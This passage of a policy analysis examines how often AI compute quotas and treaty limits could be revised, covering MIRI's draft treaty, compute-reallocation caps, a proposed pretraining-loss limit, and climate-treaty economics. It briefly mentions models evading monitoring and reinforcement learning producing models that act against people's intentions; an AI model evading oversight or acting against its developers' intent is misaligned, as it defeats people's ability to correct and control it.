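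New Zealand's reformers had some reason to hope that quota shares would make owners support lower limits, because leaving fish in the sea can mean larger catches later. AI developers have no such incentive, since using less compute this year doesn't create more of it next year. Every quota holder would gain from a higher total, so whoever sets the total would need to be independent of the companies that hold quota.

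Quotas set as fixed amounts would give builders the certainty that shares don't, but somebody would have to pay for each cut. Ten campuses as expensive as Stargate Abilene would cost about $320 billion. If a government had to reimburse two thirds of that, it would owe more than $210 billion for the first year's reduction. New Zealand's government put off cuts that would have cost far less. A fund could help if companies paid into it before the cuts and the treasury couldn't spend it on anything else. Revenue from a levy imposed on allowances after the cuts would shrink with the quota, as revenue from the fishing charge did.

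Guaranteeing amounts only to new sites would cost the state less, but other owners would take larger cuts. Suppose new data centers are guaranteed 2 million of the 10 million H100-equivalents, and the total falls to 3.3 million after a year. The new sites keep their 2 million, while everyone else falls from 8 million to 1.3 million, a cut of 83 percent instead of the 67 percent they would face if all owners were cut equally. After another year, the total is 1.1 million, which is too little for the regulator to honor the guarantees even if it switches off every other chip.

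## Proposed AI agreements that change limits quickly

Several recent proposals for AI would let someone change a limit within weeks, and one would allow it overnight. By comparison, the European Commission adjusts the supply of carbon allowances once a year, using data that are already eight months old. The AI proposals can be this fast because they mostly restrict what people do with chips and leave the chips in place. A regulator could adjust limits as algorithms improve without stranding half-built data centers, as long as the chips can still be used profitably in ways that remain legal.

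### A training limit that can change overnight

The fastest procedure is in a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to stop work toward superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every kind of thinking. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would limit the size of each training run:

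| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to $10^{22}$ operations | No permission needed |
| $10^{22}$ to $10^{24}$ operations | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing, and it may use only approved methods |
| More than $10^{24}$ operations | Banned |
| More than $10^{23}$ operations of further training on a model that predates the treaty | Banned |

A Coalition Technical Body would run the system and could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. It would answer to an Executive Council that at first has two members, the United States and China, each with a veto.

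The technical body could propose new thresholds whenever it thought them necessary. If waiting would be a security risk, its Director-General could immediately change the thresholds, the size of the largest cluster that people may run without monitoring, and which research is banned. These changes would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved them, so a tighter limit that China opposed would last a month at most. The naval treaties of the 1920s had the same weakness, because the old limits stayed in force whenever governments disagreed.

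Owners would get no notice of an emergency change, but by then one would cost them little. At 40 percent of its rated speed, a campus with 200,000 H100-equivalents, about what OpenAI's Abilene site had at the end of 2025, performs $10^{24}$ operations, the largest legal training run, in three and a half hours. If a GB200 rents for $10 an hour, that run costs a little under $3 million. An owner who had to abandon it halfway would lose less than $1.5 million, on a campus whose chips alone cost billions.

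The expensive cut would come on the day the treaty takes effect. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took three times as much compute as the treaty would allow. Anyone who had built a campus to train frontier models would have to earn revenue from running existing models instead.

### Moving chips in 120 days

The draft would require monitoring of any cluster of connected chips that exceeds 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Governments would have 120 days to get every such cluster into a facility declared to the technical body and open to inspectors. They would update their lists of chips every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any. A broken chip would still count as working until it was destroyed under supervision.

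The owner of a large data center could probably declare it at its current site. But the technical body could later ask a country to concentrate its chips in fewer places. An owner who had to move would keep the chips but lose the use of the building, cooling and power supply, which make up 20 to 30 percent of the cost. The 120 days are also less than the 150 that Epoch AI allows for fitting out a finished building, so the chips would have to go to a site that was already equipped.

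Scher and colleagues suggest that the US government could rely on the Takings Clause of the Constitution, which lets it take private property for public use if it pays fair compensation. The clause would cover seized chips. It would help less if the government lowered a training threshold, because the owner would still have the chips, and American courts are much less willing to award compensation for a rule that makes property less valuable.

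### Banning research to keep the limit steady

Fixed limits on training and cluster size become looser in effect as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues assume that efficiency triples every year. At that rate, the limit on unmonitored clusters would have to fall from 16 H100s to one in about two and a half years to stay equally strict, and inspectors would eventually need to check home computers.

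The draft also bans research that makes general AI more capable, to prevent the drift rather than keep correcting for it. The paper estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, and governments would check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. Inspectors would also read the code and data for every run above $10^{22}$ operations to detect forbidden methods.

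If the ban worked, the thresholds would rarely need revising, and the emergency power would be used for surprises. The Transformer, for instance, produced roughly two years of efficiency gains at once, according to an earlier estimate that the paper cites.

But the ban would be hard to enforce by limiting chips alone, so enforcement would depend mostly on watching people. Barnett, who also co-wrote the treaty, found that a cap of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of 36 past innovations, and anyone could keep 16 of these chips without inspection.

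The halt in the draft is meant to last, potentially for decades, until AI is no longer catastrophically dangerous. One sign of this would be a track record, built over several years, of solving problems in alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Builders of data centers and chip plants could therefore plan for a low limit but could not know when it would rise.

### Eleven years of slower progress

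Some proposed agreements would let AI improve while they are in force. *AI 2040* (Larsen, Dean and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario called Plan A, in which the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and the world delays superintelligence until 2040. Companies in several countries advance slowly together, and all AI research is public. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, offers the scenario as a recommendation, not as its best guess about what governments will do.

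A deal of that length would cover most of the investments under way now. TSMC's fifth Arizona plant will need customers until about 2036. A grid-connected American data center started in December 2026 would reach full power around June 2030, so its builder would commit money before the deal and try to earn it back under the deal's rules. Today's investors would want to know how those rules will treat existing sites, but could not find out before 2029.

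Public research would make limits easier to revise. A regulator has to guess how efficient developers are if they keep their best methods secret, but inspectors and outside researchers could test published ones. Publication would also give every developer access to the best available methods. A company that had been a year behind could then do much more with the same quota, so the regulator would have to allow for a jump in efficiency when publication began.

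In the scenario, countries also deliberately enter a state of "mutually assured compute destruction". The phrase, which echoes nuclear deterrence, presumably means that each side could destroy the other's data centers if the deal collapsed. That threat might keep governments in the deal, but it would be an unusual risk for a lender to accept. A notice period would not protect a site against attack, and ordinary insurance usually excludes war.

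*AI 2040* puts the international deal before any serious domestic regulation. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, August 2026), which shares several authors with *AI 2040*, argues for starting with domestic regulation. It argues that the US government could, with almost no preparation, require American companies to slow down. As a stopgap, the government could order them to use all their compute to run existing models for customers. The paper expects this to slow Chinese companies too, because they would have weaker American models to learn from and fewer new methods to steal.

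### From research to customers

The same group published a more detailed version in November. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would cap the share of a company's compute that goes into making AI more capable. The rest could serve customers or go to safety research. They illustrate the idea with an imaginary company:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
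| Research and training that make AI more capable | 64% | 19% |
| Customer use that feeds back into training | 2% | about 1% |
| Other customer use | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Safety and other research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The first two rows make up the company's capabilities compute, which falls from 66 percent to 20 percent.

To produce these figures, a company would log every job on its chips, including who ran it, how long it took and which models and data it used. It would convert the hours on different chips into a common unit such as H100-equivalents. AI classifiers and human reviewers would then sort the jobs, counting work that helps both safety and capabilities as capabilities.

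The company would publish the result, and an independent auditor would check it. On the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) suggest a report every two weeks. Each report would describe perhaps 30 projects that the company had classed as non-capabilities work, chosen at random but with larger projects more likely to be picked. Companies could first add the reports to the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires, and later move them into financial disclosures, where a false statement carries real legal liability.

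The strongest argument for a use limit is that it can be changed quickly. If a regulator lowered the cap on research from 20 percent of a company's compute to 15, a company at the cap with 500,000 H100-equivalents would have to move 25,000 of them to other work, which mostly means loading different software. The regulator could check compliance in the next report or the one after. The notice period could be a few weeks instead of two or three years, because nobody would have to cancel orders for electrical transformers or leave a building empty.

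### How much time a 15 percent cap would buy

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves AI faster and faster, by about a year. They don't think a year is enough to prevent disaster, and want governments to use the time to agree on a more durable arrangement, such as Plan A or MIRI's treaty.

Greenblatt's model of research progress, described earlier, gives a similar figure. Cutting capabilities compute from 66 percent of the total to 15 percent would slow progress by almost half at first. If total compute grows 2.5-fold a year and labor stays constant, an intelligence explosion that was two years away would be delayed by about a year, and one that was a year away would be delayed by eight months.

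The true delay could be longer, because AI agents now do some of the labor and the computing they use would count toward the cap. It could also be much shorter if companies found ways to do research with fewer experiments.

A cap set as a share of a company's compute also loosens as the company installs more chips. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year, 15 percent of the company's total would equal its original research compute after about 19 months. To hold the permitted amount of compute steady, a regulator would have to lower the cap to 6 percent after one year and 2.4 percent after two, even without accounting for better algorithms.

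What counts as total compute matters here. Larsen and Dean count new racks that nobody has started using as idle. If the cap applied to all installed compute, including idle chips, a company could do more research on the day it installed a new hall of servers, even if the hall had no customers yet. Leaving idle chips out of the total would remove that incentive to build.

### Whether customers would take the extra compute

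The imaginary company raises the share of its compute that serves customers from 19 percent to 51 percent, not counting use that feeds into training. If it could sell all of that compute, it would earn more than before unless prices fell by at least 63 percent. Chips were still scarce in 2026, so many customers would probably want the extra compute. The increase is also only slightly larger than the chip market's growth in a normal year.

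But in a normal year customers also get better models, which give them new reasons to buy. Under the cap, they would get more use of roughly the same models. All the leading companies would also be looking for customers in the same month. Companies could use some of the extra compute to make existing models work longer on each question, but customers would have to think the better answers were worth paying for.

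The owners with the most to lose may be companies that the cap doesn't restrict. A cloud company that only rents out chips has no research compute to reassign, so it would have to charge lower prices without having more compute to sell. In the earlier model of a 100 MW site, a permanent 10 percent fall in rents would cost the owner about 17 percent of the site's value, roughly three times the loss from opening a year late.

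A use limit can strand investments. A regulator could reduce the damage by moving compute in steps over several months and watching rental prices between steps. Long take-or-pay contracts would protect some cloud companies for a while, but their customers would negotiate lower prices when the contracts ended.

AI developers might also lose money in the long run even if the first year went well. They have signed contracts for computing power expecting each new model to bring in more revenue than the last. A cap on capabilities research delays those models, but the payments are still due on the original dates.

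### Deciding what counts as capabilities research

Larsen and Dean admit that they have no crisp definition of capabilities work and that many edge cases exist. For example, if a company tests whether a model can find flaws in its own code, the results might make the model safer, better at programming, or both. Under their broad definition, the test would count toward the cap.

Disputes like this can effectively change a limit without a vote. In the example above, safety and other research takes 11 percent of compute. If an auditor decided that a quarter of that research was capabilities work, a company exactly at its cap would be almost three percentage points over. A company can obey a new ruling in weeks, but it may have hired a team and started a long experiment based on the old interpretation. The auditor could publish rulings in advance and apply them only to new projects, which would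 give research an exemption similar to the one for half-built data centers.

Lifland and colleagues would require companies to use, for example, at least 70 percent of their compute for serving customers and at least 25 percent for safety work, and to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share. Auditors could then avoid most arguments about what the work was for by checking whether the company had published it. A company has little reason to pass off valuable capabilities research as safety research if its competitors can read it the next day. These minimums would leave at most 5 percent of compute for everything else, and the government would adjust them based on how capable the models turned out to be.

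Measurement error also limits how small the revisions can be. Dean and Larsen argue that their basic method would not withstand serious attempts to misreport, but that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of a company's total compute, a company reporting 15 percent could be using 21 percent, two fifths more than allowed. If a regulator moved the cap by one point every two weeks, each change would be too small for the auditors to detect. By the time the cap fell to 2.4 percent, the possible error would be larger than the cap.

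### When someone leaves the agreement

A company that can move its chips out of research in a few days can move them back as quickly. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, call this a compute overhang and expect a spike in capabilities if companies return the compute to research.

The overhang grows for as long as companies keep building. Suppose a country's companies accept a 15 percent cap and keep expanding their compute 2.5-fold a year. If the country withdraws after two years and its companies return to 66 percent, they will immediately have 4.4 times as much research compute, and more than six times as much as before the agreement. Under a stock limit, the country would first have to order chips and build data centers, which would give its rivals a year or two to react.

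MIRI considered this problem for its own proposed treaty, which also leaves existing chips in use. It notes that if governments dismantled the chips and the plants that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. MIRI chose the more permissive version to preserve the benefits of existing AI, and relies on verification and the threat of enforcement to deter cheating. Concentrating chips in a few known places would also make them easier to disable.

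Larsen and colleagues point out that almost every way of slowing AI down creates some overhang, and that the slowdown does net harm only if the later spurt in progress outweighs the time gained. Governments could avoid the spurt by loosening the limits gradually, but a country that had left the agreement would have no obligation to do so.

A cap on the compute used for research would be safer alongside a limit on new chips that changes less often. The cap could change every few months, while a limit on chip production or total stock, set several years ahead, would keep the overhang from growing.

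### Limiting how well a model predicts text

Another way to change limits quickly is to regulate the models themselves. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed doing this with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text after pretraining. OpenAI had tracked it privately for years. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI companies should use it to compare their models.

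A language model reads a text in small pieces called tokens and gives a probability for each possible next token. Its loss is the average of the negative logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})$$

Perplexity is $e^L$, and lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 2 is, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens.

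OpenAI tests its models on internal code that it keeps out of their training. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports several of the results:

| Loss | Perplexity | OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.7 | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.90 | 2.5 | GPT-4o and o1 |
| 0.76 | 2.1 | Models began to solve open mathematics problems |
| 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | The next range Pachocki describes, perhaps within reach in 2027 |

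Companies would agree not to train models to a loss below a set level until researchers reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior. The limit would change when they reached that milestone, with no date set for the next revision.

A limit on loss has an advantage over one on compute, because it doesn't loosen when pretraining becomes more efficient. If the limit is 0.70, a company that finds a way to reach it with a tenth of the compute still isn't allowed to go below it. Changing the limit also doesn't require anyone to take chips away, so a data center can keep serving customers at full capacity the next day. However, an owner who built the data center to train the next model would have a harder time justifying the cost.

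A regulator would have to decide quickly where to put the limit. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits a trend to OpenAI's published figures and finds that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward, seven times as fast. A company with a loss of 0.76 would take about three years to reach 0.69 at the old rate and a little over five months at the new one. Negotiators looking at the trend in January 2026 could have concluded that they had years to agree on a limit.

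The new trend is based on few models. According to the blogger thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artifact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that its test set is small. thezvi doubts that this explains the acceleration.

### Why Anthropic wants more than one measure

Kaplan replied for Anthropic on December 4. He welcomed the proposal and published his company's loss figures, but gave three reasons not to rely on loss alone.

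After pretraining a model, companies use reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good answers and can make it much more capable without changing the loss measured after pretraining. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese report, gives Kaplan's examples. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on how low loss can go would have stopped GPT-4.5 first, even though it is the weaker model.

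thezvi notes that OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A loss limit set slightly below GPT-4's loss in 2023 would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress until the end of 2025. Improvements in later training therefore cause a loss limit to drift too, so it would need revision.

Kaplan's second objection is that companies could easily make the number look worse without making the model weaker, for example by changing how they train it. Larsen and colleagues agree that auditors would have to look for such tricks, and add that it may sometimes be unclear whether a change in method is a trick.

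Third, if governments or companies limited only pretraining, developers would put more effort into reinforcement learning. Kaplan thinks this could be more dangerous, because reinforcement learning may be more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

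The two companies' figures are also not comparable, because each company tests its models on its own code. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily create a shared test. They support a loss limit even in its present form if a reasonable outsider judges compliance, partly because companies could improve the rule later. They worry more that developers would keep discovering better methods while the limit held and could use them all at once if it were lifted.

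Kaplan would also track how capable models are after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research. Each of these could trigger a tighter limit without a new decision about compute. But with more measures, companies would have more results to dispute, and a builder would have to guess which measure would tighten the limit.

OpenAI has already shown that a company can stop work on its most capable models very quickly. The Rupture Brief reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of these models in September 2026, which its leaders said put the company at a real competitive disadvantage. A voluntary pause is easier to arrange than a treaty because the company can end it whenever it likes.

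### A delay that sets its own limit

Lifland and colleagues also suggest a limit that would update automatically. Companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. Kaplan mentions a similar idea from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wants companies to wait before using their most advanced new models to develop stronger ones.

The nine-month rule would not restrict how many chips a company owns or how many customers it serves. The regulator would not have to estimate algorithmic efficiency either, since the newest permitted model would change whenever another model reached nine months old. The rule would become stricter if progress sped up. Nine months of progress lowered the loss by less than 0.02 at OpenAI's old rate, but would lower it by about 0.12 at the 2026 rate. The regulator would then have more time to study each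 large advance before a company could build on it, and could lengthen the delay to a year without affecting any data center plans.

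## Economic models of quota length and a worked example

Climate negotiators face a similar timing problem. A wind farm lasts for decades, but the Kyoto Protocol's first emission limits lasted five years and its second lasted eight. The economist Bård Harstad has modeled how this mismatch affects investment. *Climate Contracts* (Harstad, 2012) covers how emission limits should change over the life of a treaty, and *The Dynamics of Climate Agreements* (Harstad, 2016) covers when a short treaty does more harm than good.

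### Windmills and emission caps

The players are $n$ identical countries. In every period, each country decides how many windmills to build and how much to emit. Harstad (2024), in *On International Cooperation*, writes a country's payoff in one period roughly as

$$u = B(e + R) - C(G) - Kr$$

Here $e$ is energy from fossil fuels, which equals emissions, and $R$ is energy from windmills. The country benefits from both. $G$ is the greenhouse gas in the atmosphere, which every country adds to and suffers from. $K$ is the cost of a windmill and $r$ is the number the country builds in that period.

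The treaty limits $e$ but lets each country choose $r$, so the outcome depends on whether countries invest before or after they negotiate. Under a short agreement, countries build windmills before they negotiate emission limits. Bargaining then gives each country the same total amount of energy. If that amount is 100 units, a country with 40 units of wind power gets an emission allowance of 60, and a country with 10 gets 90. Each windmill a country builds therefore reduces its allowance. Economists call this hold-up, because countries that invested little can hold out for better terms from those that invested a lot.

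Countries that expect this build fewer windmills. They may build fewer than they would if they expected no treaty at all, because they expect the treaty to reduce the harm from emissions anyway. In Harstad's model, a series of short agreements can leave every country worse off than no agreement. This is more likely if there are many countries and windmills are expensive and long-lasting. There is some evidence of hold-up in real negotiations. In 2008 *The New York Times* reported that governments seeking concessions on climate targets said countries like Denmark had a built-in advantage because they already used more renewable energy.

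Under a long agreement, countries negotiate first and build afterward, so a country keeps the full benefit of its windmills until the limits expire, but the problem returns in the last period. Suppose a share $q$ of each windmill survives into the next period, and countries discount the future by a factor $\delta$. A surviving windmill saves someone from building a new one, so its true cost is $(1 - \delta q)K$. But if countries renegotiate first, all $n$ of them share the saving, and the builder treats the cost as $(1 - \delta q/n)K$. With ten countries and $\delta q = 0.8$, the true cost is $0.2K$ and the perceived cost is $0.92K$, more than four times as much.

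*Incomplete Contracts in Dynamic Games* (Harstad 2010), an early draft of the 2012 paper, concludes that limits should become tighter toward the end of a treaty, because a country with a small emission allowance needs windmills even if it will have to share their benefits later.

### What fixes the best length

If hold-up were the only problem, countries would do best to set permanent limits, but nobody knows what the limits should be in fifty years. Harstad's model adds a random shock to the stock of greenhouse gas in each period. The shocks accumulate, so a limit set today becomes less suitable as time passes. The best treaty length increases with the harm from hold-up and decreases with the variance of the shocks. If the variance is small enough, the best treaty never expires.

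A permanent treaty is also best if everyone can verify the shocks, because the countries can then write a formula that adjusts the limits in response. For compute, the equivalent shock is an unexpected change in algorithmic efficiency, which inspectors could hardly verify well enough for such a formula.

The best length also depends on what happens when a term ends. The Belfer Center's *Designing Climate Treaties*, a short 2015 summary by Harstad, recommends keeping the old limits in force until everyone agrees on new ones, as governments usually do with trade agreements. It also recommends making the old limits strict, so that countries that have built few windmills will badly need to renegotiate and will have to accept poor terms, which gives them a reason to build. In the model, governments reach the best possible outcome by repeatedly promising deep cuts and then relaxing them, although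 an observer might take this for weakness.

A compute quota that shrinks on schedule unless governments agree otherwise would be a strict default too.

### Why a data center is not a windmill

Most of Harstad's conclusions about investment change when the limit is on compute instead of emissions, because a data center makes a compute limit harder to meet, whereas a windmill makes an emission limit easier to meet.

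Hold-up can still discourage companies from building. In the climate model this is a loss for everyone, because windmills help reduce emissions. Under a compute quota, less building may be what the regulator wants, although people lose the useful work the data center would have done. Hold-up is therefore a weaker argument for long terms under a compute quota than in the climate model.

Countries might also build too much. Suppose two countries each have 500,000 H100-equivalents and plan to divide a total quota of 1 million in proportion to what each has installed. If one adds 250,000 chips before the count, it gets 60 percent of the quota, or 600,000. If the other does the same, each gets 500,000 again, and half a million new chips sit idle. New Zealand's fishing companies had a similar incentive when officials based quotas on past catches. Harstad mentions a related result from economics,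 that firms may invest more when they expect to negotiate a merger.

Which of these happens depends on how negotiators divide the quota. If they divide it by installed chips, countries have a reason to overbuild. If they divide it by population or in fixed shares, extra chips don't increase a country's quota, and hold-up is the main concern. A five-year term gives countries fewer occasions to overbuild than yearly revisions do, but a stronger incentive each time, because they keep any extra allowance for longer. Negotiators could avoid this overbuilding by counting only chips installed before they announced the talks.

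Algorithms are a closer match for Harstad's windmills. A country with better algorithms can do more with a smaller quota, so other countries could ask it to accept one. That would discourage research a little, but it would probably encourage secrecy more, since an algorithm is much easier to hide than a wind farm. Harstad also finds that tight limits encourage countries to invest in a substitute, which is awkward here because a tight compute quota gives developers more reason to look for efficient algorithms, even as it leaves them fewer chips for experiments.

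In the simplest models, at most three countries join a treaty, because the rest prefer to benefit from others' efforts. *Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements* (Battaglini and Harstad, 2016) finds that much larger groups are possible if members choose the treaty's length after seeing who has joined. A large group chooses a long treaty, while a small one chooses a short treaty in the hope of attracting more members. Under a short treaty, hold-up reduces investment in clean technology, which also hurts the countries outside and so gives them a reason to join. This may not work for compute, because a country that wants to overtake the members in AI would be pleased if they built fewer data centers.

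### The value of waiting

In Harstad's model, countries know the rules when they invest, but a data center builder often has to decide before an important ruling whether to build now or wait. The standard theory of such decisions comes from Dixit and Pindyck (1994), who treat the chance to invest as an option. A company that builds now gives up the chance to learn more first, so a project has to earn enough to cover that loss as well as its cost.

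Suppose a site costs $10 billion. It will be worth $14 billion if the next quota decision goes well and $7 billion if it goes badly, with equal chances. Building now earns an average of $0.5 billion. Waiting a year for the decision would reduce the site's value by 5 percent, but the builder could then choose to build only if the decision goes well. It would earn $3.3 billion half the time, or $1.65 billion on average. So the builder should wait, even though building now would be profitable on average.

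The required margin can be large. In *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, McDonald and Siegel (1982) used simulations and found that under ordinary conditions it can be best to wait until a project's benefits are twice its costs.

A notice period raises the site's value in the bad case. If it guaranteed enough years of operation to raise that value from $7 billion to $9.5 billion, building now would earn $1.75 billion on average, slightly more than waiting. The builder would still lose money if the quota decision went against it, but it would start building immediately. So a regulator that wants building to continue doesn't have to protect builders from all losses.

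Waiting makes sense only if builders will learn something important from the quota decision. In Stokey (2016), *Wait-and-see*, firms that expect a one-time tax change of unknown size stop investing until they learn the outcome. They then carry out the projects they had put off, which causes a temporary boom. A compute quota revised every five years could have the same effect, with little construction in the fifth year and a rush in the sixth. Small quarterly changes would give builders less reason to wait for any one of them, although many small cuts could still make a site unprofitable.

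In other models, companies have reasons not to wait. AI companies want to be first, and *Can Greater Uncertainty Hasten Investment?* (Mason and Weeds, 2003) shows that a race can reduce or even eliminate the value of waiting. If a company's returns also depend on whether others invest, uncertainty can make it invest sooner.

Long construction times also weaken the case for waiting, since a builder that waits for good news needs another two years before it can benefit. *Time-to-build and the inverse U-shape investment-uncertainty relationship* (Maoz, 2008) finds that uncertainty reduces investment when construction is quick. When construction is slow enough, moderate uncertainty increases investment and high uncertainty reduces it. *Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice* (Bar-Ilan and colleagues) finds that with long construction times, uncertainty can make firms invest slightly earlier but build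 smaller plants.

Pindyck also finds that firms choose much smaller plants when they can't undo the investment. So an uncertain quota might affect the size of data centers more than their number. A builder could start with two buildings instead of eight and keep the land for the rest.

### Quantity limits that regulators keep updating

In a classic 1974 analysis, Martin Weitzman compared limits on quantity with taxes. He assumed that the government sets its policy once, before it knows what compliance will cost, and found that the better choice depends on how steeply costs and benefits rise. *Prices versus Quantities with Policy Updating* (Pizer and Prest, 2019) shows that this result changes if the government updates its policy and companies can save permits.

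If companies correctly expect a tighter limit next year, they save permits now, which raises the price and cuts emissions before the new limit begins. If companies predict every update correctly and the government sets each limit well, the quantity limit gives the best possible result. A tax can't achieve this because nothing carries over from one year to the next. If companies predict badly or the government chooses poor limits, the advantage shifts back toward the tax.

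Even if companies can't save unused compute quota for later years, future limits affect how many chips they buy now. Someone buying chips that last five years has to consider the limits in all five, so an expected cut in 2029 reduces purchases in 2027. How predictable revisions are matters at least as much as how often they happen, and the short life of the US export rule suggests that companies would often predict them badly.

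A compute tax would also need updating. If efficiency triples every year, work that needs one H100-hour today will need a ninth of an H100-hour in two years. A tax of $1 per H100-hour would then add only 11 cents to the cost of that work.

Regulators can reduce the need for updates by tying a limit to an index, such as a country's economic output. *Indexed Regulation* (Newell and Pizer, 2008) finds that whether this helps depends on the average and variability of both the index and the ideal limit. An index of algorithmic efficiency would probably follow the ideal compute limit closely, but today's measurements of efficiency are too noisy to do so.

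### A simple formula for the interval

A short calculation can show the trade-off between revising quotas too often and too rarely. It is only illustrative, and loosely follows a 1987 model by Harris and Holmström in which rewriting a contract has a fixed cost.

Suppose each revision costs $F$, including negotiations, delayed construction and stranded equipment. Between revisions, efficiency grows by a factor of $g$ a year, so after $t$ years the quota has drifted by $rt$, where $r = \ln g$. Suppose the yearly loss from an outdated quota is $k(rt)^2$, which means that twice the drift does four times the harm. With a revision every $T$ years, the average yearly cost is

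$$\frac{F}{T} + \frac{1}{T}\int_0^T k r^2 t^2 \, dt = \frac{F}{T} + \frac{k r^2 T^2}{3}$$

The cost is lowest where its derivative is zero, which gives

$$T^* = \left(\frac{3F}{2kr^2}\right)^{1/3}$$

The result depends on the ratio $F/k$. A ratio of 1 means that one revision costs as much as a year under a quota that allows 2.7 times the intended effective compute. The table gives the best interval in months:

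| $F/k$ | g = 3 | g = 6 | g = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 0.1 | 6.0 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| 1 | 12.9 | 9.3 | 7.9 |
| 10 | 27.8 | 20.1 | 17.0 |

Increasing growth from threefold to sixfold shortens the interval by about 28 percent. The cost of a revision matters more in practice, because it can differ by a factor of a thousand between types of quota. Use limits belong near the top of the table because they are cheap to change, while stock limits belong near the bottom because cutting one can strand a campus worth billions of dollars.

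Nobody knows $F$ or $k$ precisely, but the interval depends on the cube root of $F/k$, so a tenfold error in that ratio changes the interval by only a factor of 2.2. Revising twice as often as is ideal raises the total cost by 42 percent, and revising half as often raises it by 67 percent, so an interval that is too short is somewhat safer than one that is too long.

The squared loss is the weakest assumption. If some level of effective compute would allow a catastrophe, the harm would jump at that level, and the regulator would need to revise the quota before effective compute reached it, whatever the revision cost.

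The formula also assumes that the quota stays flat between revisions. If the regulator instead publishes a quota that shrinks threefold a year, and efficiency grows sixfold a year, the remaining drift is twofold a year. With $F/k = 1$, the best interval rises from about 9 months to 17.5.

### What notice adds to the cost

Longer notice lowers $F$ but lets the quota drift for longer. With $N$ years of notice, a new number is already $N$ years old when it begins to apply, and the average yearly loss from drift becomes

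$$k r^2 \left(N^2 + NT + \frac{T^2}{3}\right)$$

With yearly revisions, three years' notice makes this loss 37 times as large as it would be without notice.

Even if notice made revisions free, the regulator would still lose at least $kr^2N^2$, the loss from revising continuously. Without notice, the lowest total cost is $kr^2(T^*)^2$. Notice can therefore be worthwhile only if it is shorter than $T^*$, the best interval without notice. In the bottom row of the table, with threefold growth, that interval is 2.3 years, so two years' notice might be worthwhile but three years' could not be.

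This is a strong argument against long notice for a flat quota. It is weaker if the regulator forecasts efficiency growth and announces a quota suited to the date the cut takes effect. Then $r$ measures only the forecast error, the best interval is longer, and the regulator can give more notice.

### One campus under four schedules

Suppose a company starts building a campus in year 0, when its quota is 500,000 H100-equivalents. The campus opens in year 2 with that many chips, which last until year 7. The comparison rests on these assumptions:

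- Efficiency grows sixfold a year.
- At each revision, the regulator chooses the number that would restore the original effective compute on that day. It doesn't forecast.
- Yearly revisions begin in year 1. With three years' notice, the first cut takes effect in year 4.
- The company finishes the campus whatever happens, and can't sell chips or buy allowances.
- In the fourth schedule, a use limit holds research to the original effective compute. The regulator therefore leaves the stock limit at 500,000, and customers rent every chip that research can't use.

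Stranded capacity is the share of the chips' five-year working life during which the quota forbids running them. Growth is the highest effective compute that the limits allow before year 7, compared with year 0.

| Schedule | Stranded capacity | Growth for research | Growth for all uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock limit fixed for five years | 40% | 7,776 times | 7,776 times |
| Stock limit revised yearly, no notice | 99% | 6 times | 6 times |
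| Stock limit revised yearly, three years' notice | 56% | 1,296 times | 1,296 times |
| Stock limit with three years' notice, use limit revised quarterly | 0% | 1.6 times | About 280,000 times |

Under the five-year limit, the campus runs at full size for three years, until its allowance falls to 64 chips in year 5. A campus started in year 3 would open on the day of the cut and never run at full size, so companies would rush to build at the start of each term.

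With yearly revisions and no notice, the company may run only about 14,000 of its chips on opening day. A sensible company would stop building after the first cut in year 1, before most of the chips arrived, and would lose mainly what it had spent on construction.

Three years' notice gives the campus two full years. The financial loss is probably smaller than 56 percent, because chips tend to earn the most when they are new. The regulator could improve this schedule considerably by forecasting. If it announced in year 1 the number it would need in year 4, stranded capacity would rise only from 56 to 60 percent. Effective compute would still reach 1,296 times its original level just before the first cut, but if the forecasts were right, it would never again exceed six times the original level.

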